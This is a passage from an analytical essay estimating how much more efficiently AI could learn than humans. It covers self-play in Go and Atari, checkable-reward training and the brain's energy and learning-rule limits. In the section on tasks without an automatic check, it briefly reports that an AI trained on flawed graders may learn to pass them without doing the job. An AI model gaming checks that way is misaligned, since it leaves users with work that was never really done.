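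The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest improvement in the other study. That study also took its figure for better data from earlier research and did not test it. The evidence suggests that since 2019, better data has contributed more than changes in method to progress in small training runs. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the frontier, where changes in method may matter more than their measured savings suggest because many of them made very large training runs possible.

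Forecasts extrapolate from past software progress. If much of that progress came from better data, the forecasts assume that data will keep improving at a similar rate.

### Above the human-quality ceiling

In September 2026, Davidson argued in an essay for Forethought that it may not. Most past improvements drew on quality already present in human work, by filtering out bad pages or having experts write down what they knew. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for use as training examples. This kind of improvement ends at the human-quality ceiling. To go further, an AI has to construct better material itself. It might think for a long time to write a demonstration better than any it has learned from, or design tasks that teach it to build better software than any that exists.

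Davidson expects this to slow progress but not halt it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it, so an expert can already build a training task that no human could complete, and an AI that learns to complete it produces data above the ceiling. He also thinks progress could still accelerate, because the lack of human material makes every later step harder by about the same factor. In his example, two steps that would have taken 4 months and 1 month instead take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

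That argument assumes that the extra difficulty stays about the same from step to step. If good work became harder to recognise the further AI moved beyond human ability, later steps would slow more than earlier ones, and progress might stop accelerating. Davidson also suggests that data may become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Today's pace would then already include the slowdown, and progress would speed up once AI had passed the ceiling. He thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, because extracting knowledge and constructing it are different kinds of work. However, he accepts that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect must be small.

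Davidson's essay is about the speed of progress, whereas the multiplier of 3 to 300 is about how far progress could go, so slower progress would not by itself lower the upper end. But the support for values below the ceiling is very different from the support for values above it. Even if Bloom's two standard deviations held for a year of teenagers' schooling, the speed-up would be only 6 times. Reaching 300 would require another factor of 50 from data that no human could provide.

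There is a historical reason to think gains of this size are possible. Einstein needed years to work out general relativity, and a student can now learn it in a course. Davidson remarks that people understand the theory far better today than Einstein did in 1917. But students can learn it this quickly because many physicists spent decades developing better explanations.

An AI would also need compute to produce such data, and we can estimate roughly how much. For a network with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on one takes about 6N. Suppose the AI writes 100 tokens of reasoning and rejected drafts for every token it keeps. Each training token then takes about 200N FLOP to make and 6N to learn from, or about 34 times as much compute as the training alone. If data of this quality made training 300 times more efficient, the net gain would be only about 9 times.

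Each training run's share of the compute used to make the data falls if many runs use the same data. With 100 runs, each one's share would be 2N per token, and the net gain would be 225-fold. Reuse on that scale seems unlikely in a software intelligence explosion, since each new generation of AI would need better data than the last. Automatic checking could reduce the compute needed in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer. The full 300-fold gain requires both data far better than anything people have made and a way of making it that takes little compute. Counting only what human teaching supports would put the upper end nearer 10, which would take about 1.5 OOMs off the high end of the list.

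## Learning from self-play and automatically checked answers

When a program can score a task, an AI can practise it and produce training data better than any human work. The rules of a board game determine who won, a set of tests can show whether code works, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. This kind of practice has made programs far better than the best human players. It also uses a lot of computation, which any estimate of learning efficiency has to include.

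### How self-play works

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and had no information about Go except the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its single neural network, which takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

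1. Play: the program plays a game against itself.
2. Search: before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network's move probabilities steer the search towards promising moves, and its win estimates score the positions it reaches.
3. Learn: training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its win estimates closer to the actual result.

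The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first choices. Each round of training on the search's results improves those first choices, which makes the next search stronger. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about three games in four.

The team also trained the same type of network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted them better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

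### Millions of games against a professional's lifetime

AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version trained partly on human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after three days. A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The World Economic Forum (2017) gave the best human player, Ke Jie, a rating of about 3,700, though ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable.

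*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life.

| Learner | Games | Multiple of Lee's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | 50,000 | 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 100 million or more | 2,000 or more |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 580 |
| KataGo (2019) | 4.2 million | 84 |

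If AlphaGo Zero played at a steady rate, it had completed about 2.4 million games when it overtook AlphaGo Lee. It probably passed Lee Sedol himself a little earlier, so it needed somewhat less than 50 times his experience to match him.

Further gains in strength took much more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the three-day version at about 4,500 Elo. The 40-day version was roughly 700 points stronger, but it played six times as many games with a network twice as deep, so it used about 12 times the computation.

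Counting only Lee's own games may bias the comparison against the program, because professionals also learn from teachers, books and other people's games. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover standard corner sequences that a student can look up. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests comparing the games of its successor, AlphaZero, with all the games that professionals have ever played. He considers neural networks roughly as good as people at learning from little data once the comparison is fair. Comparing with all professional games would be right for judging how efficiently humanity as a whole learned Go, but the estimates of human lifetime learning are about one person, who can learn from what others have worked out.

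### KataGo and the computation behind each game

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reduced the computation needed for self-play training about 50-fold. His program, KataGo, trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, the equivalent of one chip running for 1.4 years. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of DeepMind's approach, which had taken 74 chip-years on the same type of chip.

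Each chip can do at most about 1.25e14 FLOP per second, so KataGo's training took no more than 5.5e21 FLOP. At one hour per game, Lee's 50,000 games took 1.8e8 seconds, or 1.8e23 FLOP at the usual estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain. By this rough count, KataGo used 84 times as many games as a professional but at most a thirtieth of the computation. ELF OpenGo's upper limit of 2.9e23 FLOP is slightly above the professional's total, so machine and human were roughly equal in computation before Wu's improvements gave the machine a clear advantage.

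In Go, a machine is less sample-efficient than a person but probably more training-efficient. This is uncertain, because at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, the professional would use only a third of KataGo's maximum compute. Part of KataGo's advantage also comes from specialisation, since its network only plays Go, while much of a player's brain is doing other things even during a game.

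Many of Wu's improvements get more feedback from the same computation. In DeepMind's method, the network learns to estimate the winner from a single win or loss per game. That result is noisy because one late blunder can lose a game that was going well. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the correction applies to that corner instead of the whole position. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

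Another change was to search thoroughly on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, so the program finished more games. Removing this change made training take 1.37 times as long. The measured gains from six groups of techniques multiply to about 9, short of 50. Wu thinks that 9 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the test runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. Some of the gains may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between chess and Go.

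### Practising inside a learned model

A Go program can practise in simulation because the rules specify exactly what each move will do. In other settings, a program can learn to predict the results of its actions and then practise using those predictions. It then needs real experience only to build and correct this predictive model, called a world model.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, gave their program EfficientZero about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. They scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player after about two hours of getting used to the game. EfficientZero's mean score was 1.94 and its median was 1.09. DQN, an influential earlier program, needed 500 times as much play for similar results.

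The mean is misleadingly high because of a few games. In Breakout, EfficientZero improved on random play by 14 times as much as the human did. In Private Eye, it scored 97 points against the human's 69,571. It beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. Its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), raised the median to 1.29 and beat the human in 15 games, but scored zero in Freeway, where the human scored about 30.

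These programs started from nothing, while the human players had years of experience with moving objects, obstacles and other games. So learning programs don't always need more experience than people, at least in simple games. But researchers have competed on the same benchmark for years, and the two hours exclude all the play they used to design and tune their methods.

Richer feedback explains much of EfficientZero's success, as it does for KataGo. The most important change was to compare each predicted game state with the state that actually followed. That gives the program hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, while the reward provides only one. Without this comparison, the mean score fell from 1.94 to 0.88.

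Learned models now work in much more complicated settings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a program that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from recordings and from practice inside its own model, without playing the real game. *AcceRL* (2026) describes a robot-training system that uses images from one real attempt as starting points for many imagined ones.

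All this saves experience but not necessarily computation. An early system called SimPLe alternated between collecting 6,400 frames of real play and practising on 16,000 imagined sequences, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). An Atari game needs far less computation than a neural network that imitates it, so imagined practice is worthwhile only when real play is scarce. The amount of computation can be reduced, however. On a set of simulated robot tasks, Wang and colleagues nearly matched a rival method's scores by imagining 32 future states per decision instead of 9,216.

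A fair test of training efficiency would count all the compute used. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) does this for two puzzle games, including the chip time spent updating the world model, generating imagined play and learning from that play. Forethought's headroom needs the same accounting because it measures capability per FLOP, not per unit of real experience.

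### Checkable rewards for language models

A language model can practise in a similar way on mathematics and programming. It writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing the final answer with the correct one, running tests or verifying a proof. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the successful ones. This method, called reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, can produce solutions better than any in the model's training text, and so exceed the human-quality ceiling.

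A pass or fail gives the model at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. For a network with N parameters, writing a 10,000-token attempt takes about 20,000N FLOP, and learning from it takes another 60,000N. Learning to predict one token of ordinary text takes 6N FLOP, and at Chinchilla's loss that token carries about 2.8 bits. For attempts of this length, a bit of pass-or-fail feedback therefore takes at least 37,000 times as much computation as a bit from ordinary text.

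The factor of 37,000 overstates the difference in how much the model learns per FLOP, because most of the information in a page of text is about wording and incidental facts, whereas the reward is about the skill the developer wants. The gap still explains why developers start with a model that has already learned a great deal from text, and why KataGo's trick of predicting the parts of a result could be valuable elsewhere.

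How much a model learns also depends on how difficult the problems are. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a set of 16 attempts has a 98% chance of containing no success, and training then has nothing to reinforce. At a success rate of 20%, the chance of at least one success is 97%. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, since the opponent is always as strong as the learner. In mathematics or programming, someone has to keep supplying problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

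A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate on the first attempt to 63%, each use of the model needs up to 100 times less computation, but the model could already find the solution. The training adds more than reliability if the newly reliable skills let the model solve problems it could never solve before. AlphaGo Zero achieved this starting from random moves, so the method can produce new skills as well as improve existing ones. Whether a language model goes equally far depends on a supply of problems that get harder in small enough steps.

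AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, is an early example of what such training can achieve. It practised on millions of problems, using the proof checker Lean to verify its attempts. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored enough for a silver medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but the programs needed up to three days for some problems.

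These proofs are strong evidence of capability but don't measure learning per FLOP. To measure that, we would need to know how much computation went into training the system, generating its practice material and searching for the proofs, and we can't work these out from the number of days. AlphaProof had also learned from human mathematics before it began to practise. It kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, so the three days include both learning and search.

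### Charging for the practice

None of the seven multipliers on Forethought's list is specifically for self-generated practice, and adding one would count the same gains twice. Practice produces better examples than people can provide, which belongs under the entry for data quality, and an almost unlimited number of them, which belongs under the entry for too little data.

AlphaGo Zero used far more computation to generate practice games than to learn from them. If one evaluation of a position by the network is one unit of computation, choosing a move took about 1,600 units. Learning from a position took about three, since training a network takes three times as much computation as running it. The three-day run learned from 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats. If games lasted 200 moves on average, the program produced about 1 billion positions and learned from each about 1.5 times, using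 four or five units per position. Generating the games therefore took around 360 times as much computation as learning from them.

Counting only the compute used for learning, and not the compute used to generate the self-play data, would understate the compute needed for training by a factor of 360. That error is larger than the top of Forethought's range for data quality, which is a factor of 300.

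Reusing self-play games can reduce the compute needed per network, but this mainly helps networks catch up to existing programs. DeepMind's team trained four different networks on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, and a developer could do the same to match AlphaGo Zero's strength with less compute, but that is only a downward gain. To become stronger than the program that played the games, a network needs new and better games. KataGo therefore trained on a moving window of recent games, dropping the oldest positions. Forethought's headroom consists of upward gains, so its estimate should be reduced to account for most of the compute used to generate practice.

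### Tasks without an automatic check

Sceptics say that most valuable skills need real practice, which a company cannot generate in a data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that text about a task rarely records how to do it. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work. Training on text about winning elections or negotiating deals is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More sample-efficient learning doesn't help if there are no relevant data.

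Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Success in business depends on how customers react, and some of their preferences appear only when someone offers them a product. Even in programming, automatic checks are imperfect. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software projects. An AI trained heavily on a flawed check may learn to pass it without doing the job.

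Self-play can also leave weaknesses that only a different kind of opponent reveals, even in Go, where the rules score every game perfectly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that opponents trained to exploit superhuman Go programs can defeat them.

Forethought replies that trained networks transfer poorly to new tasks but learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go separately. Human learning likewise evolved for life on the savannah but also works for mathematics. An AI company could therefore develop a better learning algorithm on checkable tasks and apply it elsewhere. If it needed data from real work, recording 1,000 people in a given job for four months could supply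 over 300 years of experience.

Reed replies that nobody can tell which learning algorithm is better without trying them on a varied set of real problems. Forethought proposes developing algorithms on some digital tasks, testing them on very different ones, such as computer games and accounting software, and then checking the best algorithms on a few real tasks.

The evidence favours Forethought on the narrower point. EfficientZero V2 beat a leading general-purpose algorithm on 50 of 66 tasks, which ranged from video games to simulated robots. But all of those tasks have a clear score and let the learner start again after a failure, so the results are evidence only of transfer from one checkable task to another. The same algorithms remain untested on tasks where success is slow to appear or hard to define.

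AI research, the skill that matters most for a software intelligence explosion, falls in between. An AI company has direct access to the work and can measure whether a new training method lowers loss. But each check may require a whole training run, which is very expensive for one result. Forethought also accepts that skills learned by reinforcement learning still generalise only to a limited extent, and that there is little data demonstrating research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments.

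Skills that are hard to check could limit the total gain. Suppose half of the computation for training an AI researcher goes to checkable skills and half to the rest, with no transfer between them. If better data cut the computation for the first half by a factor of 300 and for the second by a factor of only 3, the total would fall by a factor of about 6. If 90% of the computation went to checkable skills, the total would fall by a factor of about 28. A gain near 300 therefore requires either that almost everything an AI researcher does is easy to check or that skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to the rest.

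## Energy, wiring, development and evolution as limits on the brain

Two other entries on the list concern the learner itself rather than its data. Forethought estimates a gain of 3 to 100 times from escaping the brain's physical constraints and 3 to 30 times from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. Together they contribute about 1 to 3.5 orders of magnitude.

Biology limits the brain in many ways, but removing a limit does not always make learning more efficient. With ten times the energy, a brain could do ten times the computation and would probably learn more, but it might not learn more per FLOP. The headroom measures capability per FLOP, so a limit belongs in the multiplier only if lifting it would let a learner gain more capability from the same computation.

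### A supply of 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. At the usual estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second, it performs about 5e13 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues put today's chips at about 1e13 FLOP per joule and the physical limit for ordinary computing at about 3e19. They calculate that limit by dividing Landauer's limit of 3e20 bit erasures per joule by 10 erasures per operation. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.

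| Machine | FLOP per joule | Energy for 1e24 FLOP (one human lifetime of learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI chips | 1e13 | 28,000 kWh |
| Human brain | 5e13 | 5,600 kWh |
| Chips at the rough Landauer limit | 3e19 | 0.009 kWh |

By these figures, the brain is five times as energy-efficient as a chip and about 6 OOMs short of the limit. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation gives a gap of about 4 to 8 OOMs. The limit applies only to computing that erases information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could in principle be even more efficient.

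These 6 OOMs would come from more energy-efficient chips, not better software. A learner that uses 1e24 FLOP with the same algorithm and data ends up with the same abilities in every row of the table, and only its energy use changes. Davidson and colleagues therefore count gains in chip technology separately from gains in software. Adding the 6 OOMs to Forethought's 6 to 16 would wrongly suggest that software alone could improve by up to 22 OOMs, because the extra 6 require chips that nobody has built.

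Energy scarcity could still matter indirectly if it forced the brain to use a worse algorithm. How the brain spends its energy can help us judge whether it did.

### The energy cost of signals and of learning

Communication uses most of the brain's energy. According to *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity*, neurons use 44% of their energy to pass signals across synapses, 16% to fire, 15% to stay ready to fire and 25% for general upkeep. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided energy use differently, separating computation (combining inputs within a neuron) from communication (sending the result elsewhere). They found that long-distance communication in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication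 overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts. According to both versions, a neuron uses 1e8 times more energy per bit than an ideal device would. That is 2 OOMs more than the gap in the table, but it applies to bits processed by a neuron rather than to FLOP.

Each synapse also uses energy continuously. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, every second. On the usual estimate, the brain's 1e14 synapses each do about 10 FLOP per second, so one FLOP takes roughly 20,000 ATP molecules. Energy use per synapse hardly changes as an animal grows up, so a brain with twice as many synapses would need about twice the energy for them.

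A larger energy supply would therefore allow more synapses and more signals, and so more FLOP, but it might not increase learning per FLOP. The brain saves energy partly through sparse coding, where only a small share of neurons are active at once. AI developers save computation in a similar way when they build models that use only part of the network for each token. In this respect, scarce energy may have pushed evolution towards an algorithm that wastes little computation.

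Forming memories also takes energy. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* describes experiments in which researchers trained fruit flies to associate two stimuli and then took away their food. Flies that had formed long-term memories died about 20% sooner than untrained ones. In another experiment, forcing starving flies to form such memories shortened their lives by 30%. If changing synapses takes this much energy, an animal may have to be selective about what it learns, and an AI without that limit could learn more from the same experience.

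Estimates for larger brains suggest that learning takes much less of their energy. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* calculates that long-term changes to synapses use at most 1 to 10% as much energy as electrical signalling in humans and macaques, except under implausible assumptions about noise. An estimate from rat brains puts the figure at 4 to 11% of the energy used for fast excitatory transmission, or at most 5% of all the energy neurons use. An energy demand too small to affect a well-fed mammal may still affect a starving fly. Learning can also save energy, since *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* reports that mice used less glucose on a task once they had learned it.

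In machine learning, by contrast, two-thirds of the training computation goes to working out how to change the network, by the usual count of 6N FLOP per token for a network with N parameters. If the brain spends only a few per cent of its energy on changing synapses, either it uses very little energy to work out the changes or it learns less from each experience than its energy supply would allow. We can't tell which from energy figures, because working out the changes may be part of ordinary signalling.

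### Slow signals, long wires and separate synapses

Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 1 to 100 metres per second, millions of times slower than signals in a computer. A message between distant parts of the brain can take tens of milliseconds, so the brain can't run long chains of reasoning quickly. But faster signals would mainly increase FLOP per second, and Forethought's model counts speed separately.

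Distance also restricts which parts of the brain can connect. White matter, the tissue made of long fibres, takes up a larger share of larger brains. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that large brains probably give up some computing power to limit their volume, energy use and signal delays. A network that could link any two parts without these limits might solve the same problem in fewer steps, which would be a real gain per FLOP. The closest equivalent in AI is attention, the mechanism in a transformer that lets each token draw on every earlier one. However, *Beyond scaling* notes that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the length of the text, much as wiring grows faster than the brain it connects. Nobody seems to have measured how much better a brain would learn if its wiring took up no space, used no energy and caused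 no delays.

An image-recognition network can use the same set of weights to detect edges anywhere in a picture, which is called weight sharing. The brain cannot copy a synapse's strength to other places, so it needs a separate detector for each part of the visual field. If there are 1,000 parts, each picture gives a shared detector 1,000 examples to learn from, but gives each separate detector only one. Running the detectors takes the same number of FLOP in both cases, so sharing could make learning this one skill up to 1,000 times as efficient.

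The gain over a lifetime must be far smaller. Genes can lay out many similar circuits before learning starts, and basic vision is only an early part of what people learn. The brain also shares weights over time, so it already has part of this advantage in reading or reasoning. Someone reading a page uses the same circuits for each word in turn, whereas a transformer applies copies of the same weights to many words at once.

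### Birth, childhood and critical periods

A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which limits the size of the brain at birth. The limit on the adult brain is looser because the brain keeps growing after birth, reaching its adult volume at around age six (*Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*). Without the limit at birth, people might have larger brains or need less care as infants. But a larger brain has more synapses and uses more FLOP, so it would be no more efficient unless the extra size itself saved computation, and the evidence on larger networks does not support that.

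Feeding the growing brain may be a tighter constraint. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014) calculates from brain scans that the brain's demand for glucose peaks in childhood, at 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of its total daily needs. The body grows most slowly when the brain's demand is highest, as one would expect if the two compete for energy. An older estimate, cited in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, is 87% of resting energy use for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds. The estimates differ for the middle of childhood, but both are far above the share in adults, which is 20 to 25% in humans and about 8% in other primates.

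A hominid with a bigger brain would have needed more food for years before it could gather much of its own, which is a good explanation for why human brains didn't evolve to be bigger. Escaping this constraint lets an AI developer buy more computation, but the headroom estimate holds computation fixed, so that gain doesn't count toward it.

Critical periods are stretches of childhood in which experience shapes certain circuits far more easily than it does later, as when young children pick up the accent of a new country. Synapse density peaks at two to three years of age, and the brain then removes many synapses. If a brain went on computing at the same rate but learned less from that computation, an AI that stayed flexible would learn more per FLOP. For example, if synapses changed at the full rate for the first 10 years of life and at half that rate for the next 20, keeping the full rate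 throughout would increase the total change by 50%.

Even this modest gain might not be real, because a circuit that stays easy to alter can lose what it has learned. AI developers make progressively smaller changes to a network towards the end of training, since large ones would keep moving it away from a good solution. Critical periods may serve the same purpose in the brain by limiting later changes to its circuits.

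### Backpropagation and the brain's learning rule

That leaves the way the brain decides which synapses to change. A network that gives a wrong answer contains a great many connections that could have caused the mistake. Neural networks solve this problem with backpropagation. After the network has produced an answer, the training program measures the error at the output and sends it backwards, one layer at a time:

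δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(aₗ)

Here δₗ is the share of the error assigned to layer l, Wₗ₊₁ holds the weights between that layer and the next, aₗ is the total input to each neuron, σ′ is how strongly a neuron responds to a small change in its input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The program then changes each weight in proportion to the error on its output side and the activity on its input side. This moves every weight, however deep in the network, in the direction that reduces the final error.

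A brain would have trouble using backpropagation, for three classic reasons listed in the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026). A synapse has no direct access to errors that arise many layers away. The error would have to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but synapses work in only one direction. Neurons also send all-or-nothing spikes, so the derivative σ′ has no clear value. Most neuroscientists therefore expect the brain to use local rules, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the cells it connects and perhaps a general signal such as reward.

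In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as suggesting that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". GPT-3 had about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it held far broader knowledge than any person. This is good evidence that backpropagation stores a lot of knowledge per parameter, but weaker evidence about learning efficiency, because the models were also trained on far more text than any person could read.

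Gwern adds that researchers have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949 and that none has clearly beaten backpropagation. The table compares some of the more recent methods with backpropagation on ImageNet, an image test with 1,000 categories of photograph, and CIFAR-100, a smaller one with 100. The CIFAR-100 results are from Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, and the others are from the survey.

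| Method | How the error reaches earlier layers | Test | Correct | Correct with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feedback alignment | Separate return connections that come to match the forward ones | ImageNet | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Weight mirror | Return connections that learn to copy the forward ones | ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | A small helper network at each layer | CIFAR-100 | 50 to 55% | 68% |
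| Direct feedback alignment | Fixed random connections from the output | CIFAR-100 | 15 to 27% | 68% |
| Forward-Forward | No error sent back; each layer has its own goal | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |

The methods that nearly match backpropagation still send detailed errors back through the network and remove only the need for perfectly matched connections. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that equals backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a large language model with comparable computation. Hardware may explain some of this gap, because researchers test all these rules on chips that suit backpropagation. But the usual case for local rules rests on benefits other than capability per FLOP. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists less data transfer between layers, updates that can run in parallel and, on suitable chips, lower energy use.

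### The case for the brain's method

Song and colleagues argue that the brain uses a different principle, which is better than backpropagation in the conditions animals face. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024), they call it prospective configuration. The network first works out what its activity should have been and only then changes its weights. They tested it in predictive coding networks, where each layer tries to predict the activity of the next:

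1. Fix the first layer at the input and the last layer at the correct answer.
2. Let the neurons in between adjust their activity in small steps until the total mismatch between the layers' predictions and their actual activity is as low as possible.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the mismatch on one side of the connection and the activity on the other, which needs only local information.

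In the paper's example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because its ear is injured. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led from the sight of the river to the expected sound. Some of those connections also supported the expectation of smelling salmon, so that expectation weakens too, although it was right. In prospective configuration, the neurons between the sight of the river and the two predictions settle at a lower level of activity before the connections change. This lower activity would weaken the salmon prediction, so the network strengthens the connection to the salmon smell to compensate.

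The method beat backpropagation when the networks updated after every example, switched between two tasks, had few examples to learn from, or had to adapt to changed labels. It also did better on three simple control problems. Animals learn under these conditions, and they cannot average over a large batch of experiences before learning from them.

But most of the networks were tiny, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song's team chose this size for the main image test because very large networks scored above 95% on it whatever the learning rule. A somewhat larger network also did better with prospective configuration on a harder set of colour photographs. These results leave open whether the advantage holds in networks with billions of parameters.

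On a digital chip, the method also takes much more compute than backpropagation. For a network with N weights, each step of adjustment takes about 4N FLOP, half to calculate the predictions and half to pass the mismatches back. Changing the weights takes another 2N. The team allowed up to 128 steps, but the process usually stopped after about 60. Each update therefore takes roughly 240N FLOP, compared with 6N for backpropagation. To be equally training-efficient, the network would have to learn as much from one example as backpropagation learns from 40, or from 86 if it used all 128 steps.

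Deeper networks need more steps. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) says about five steps per layer is typical, so a network with 100 layers would need 500 steps and more than 300 times the computation of backpropagation. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), predictive coding trained more slowly than backpropagation on the same chip, and the gap widened with depth, partly because the software could not update all the layers at once. Song and colleagues point to a variant that is about as fast as backpropagation because it changes the weights after every step. They also point to analogue hardware in which physical processes would do the settling.

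In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022), Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues proved that predictive coding converges to points where backpropagation would also stop changing the weights, so in principle it can learn equally well. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), Innocenti showed that letting the network's activity settle before updating the weights provides information about the curvature of the problem that ordinary backpropagation ignores. This would explain faster learning per example, but he also wrote that the reported advantages "have not been consistently observed". His improved version trained networks of more than 100 layers, though only on simple tasks, and he thinks local learning may need non-digital chips to be competitive.

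The way the brain learns may also be closer to backpropagation than the objections suggest. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit in which separate neurons carry the errors and learning continues without pauses. The circuit behaves much like backpropagation when the error signals are weak, but when they are strong, it moves its neurons towards target activity before changing their connections, as in prospective configuration.

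These results allow a rough check on the range of 3 to 100 for physical constraints. If the brain takes dozens of steps to settle before each update, and a simulation would have to compute every step, then an AI that got equally good updates from backpropagation would use about 40 to 90 times less computation, which is near the top of the range. But the brain's updates would be better than backpropagation's, and this would cancel some of the saving, perhaps all of it when data are scarce. If the brain approximates backpropagation directly, there is little to save. The learning rule could therefore account for anything from none to most of Forethought's upper figure, depending on how the brain learns, which neuroscience has not yet established.

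AI already has these advantages, whatever they are worth. Backpropagation and weight sharing are standard, so ASARA would use both, and Forethought estimates that it would still need 100 to a million times as much computation as a person. The advantages raise the ceiling on AI's learning efficiency only if researchers also find what makes people such efficient learners, and if that works with backpropagation and shared weights. If human efficiency depends on local learning, as Song's work suggests it might, the gain from learning as people do could not simply be multiplied by the gain from backpropagation and weight sharing.

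### Limits that AI chips impose

Machines have different constraints from the brain. A brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it, while a chip has to fetch weights from memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them, roughly 64,000 times more. *Neuromorphic engineering* puts the energy to load a byte from another chip at a thousand times that of an addition. The ratio varies with the type of memory and arithmetic, but like the brain, a computer spends most of its energy moving information.

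This affects which algorithms are practical, as well as electricity bills. A chip that fetched every weight separately for each example would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. Developers avoid this by processing large batches of examples together, so that each fetched weight is used for many examples. The network then learns from the average of the batch and cannot use what it learned from one example to interpret another in the same batch. An algorithm that learned from each experience in turn, as people do, might need fewer FLOP in total but still be impractical on current chips. The memory limit could therefore offset some of the advantage AI gets from not having the brain's wiring constraints.

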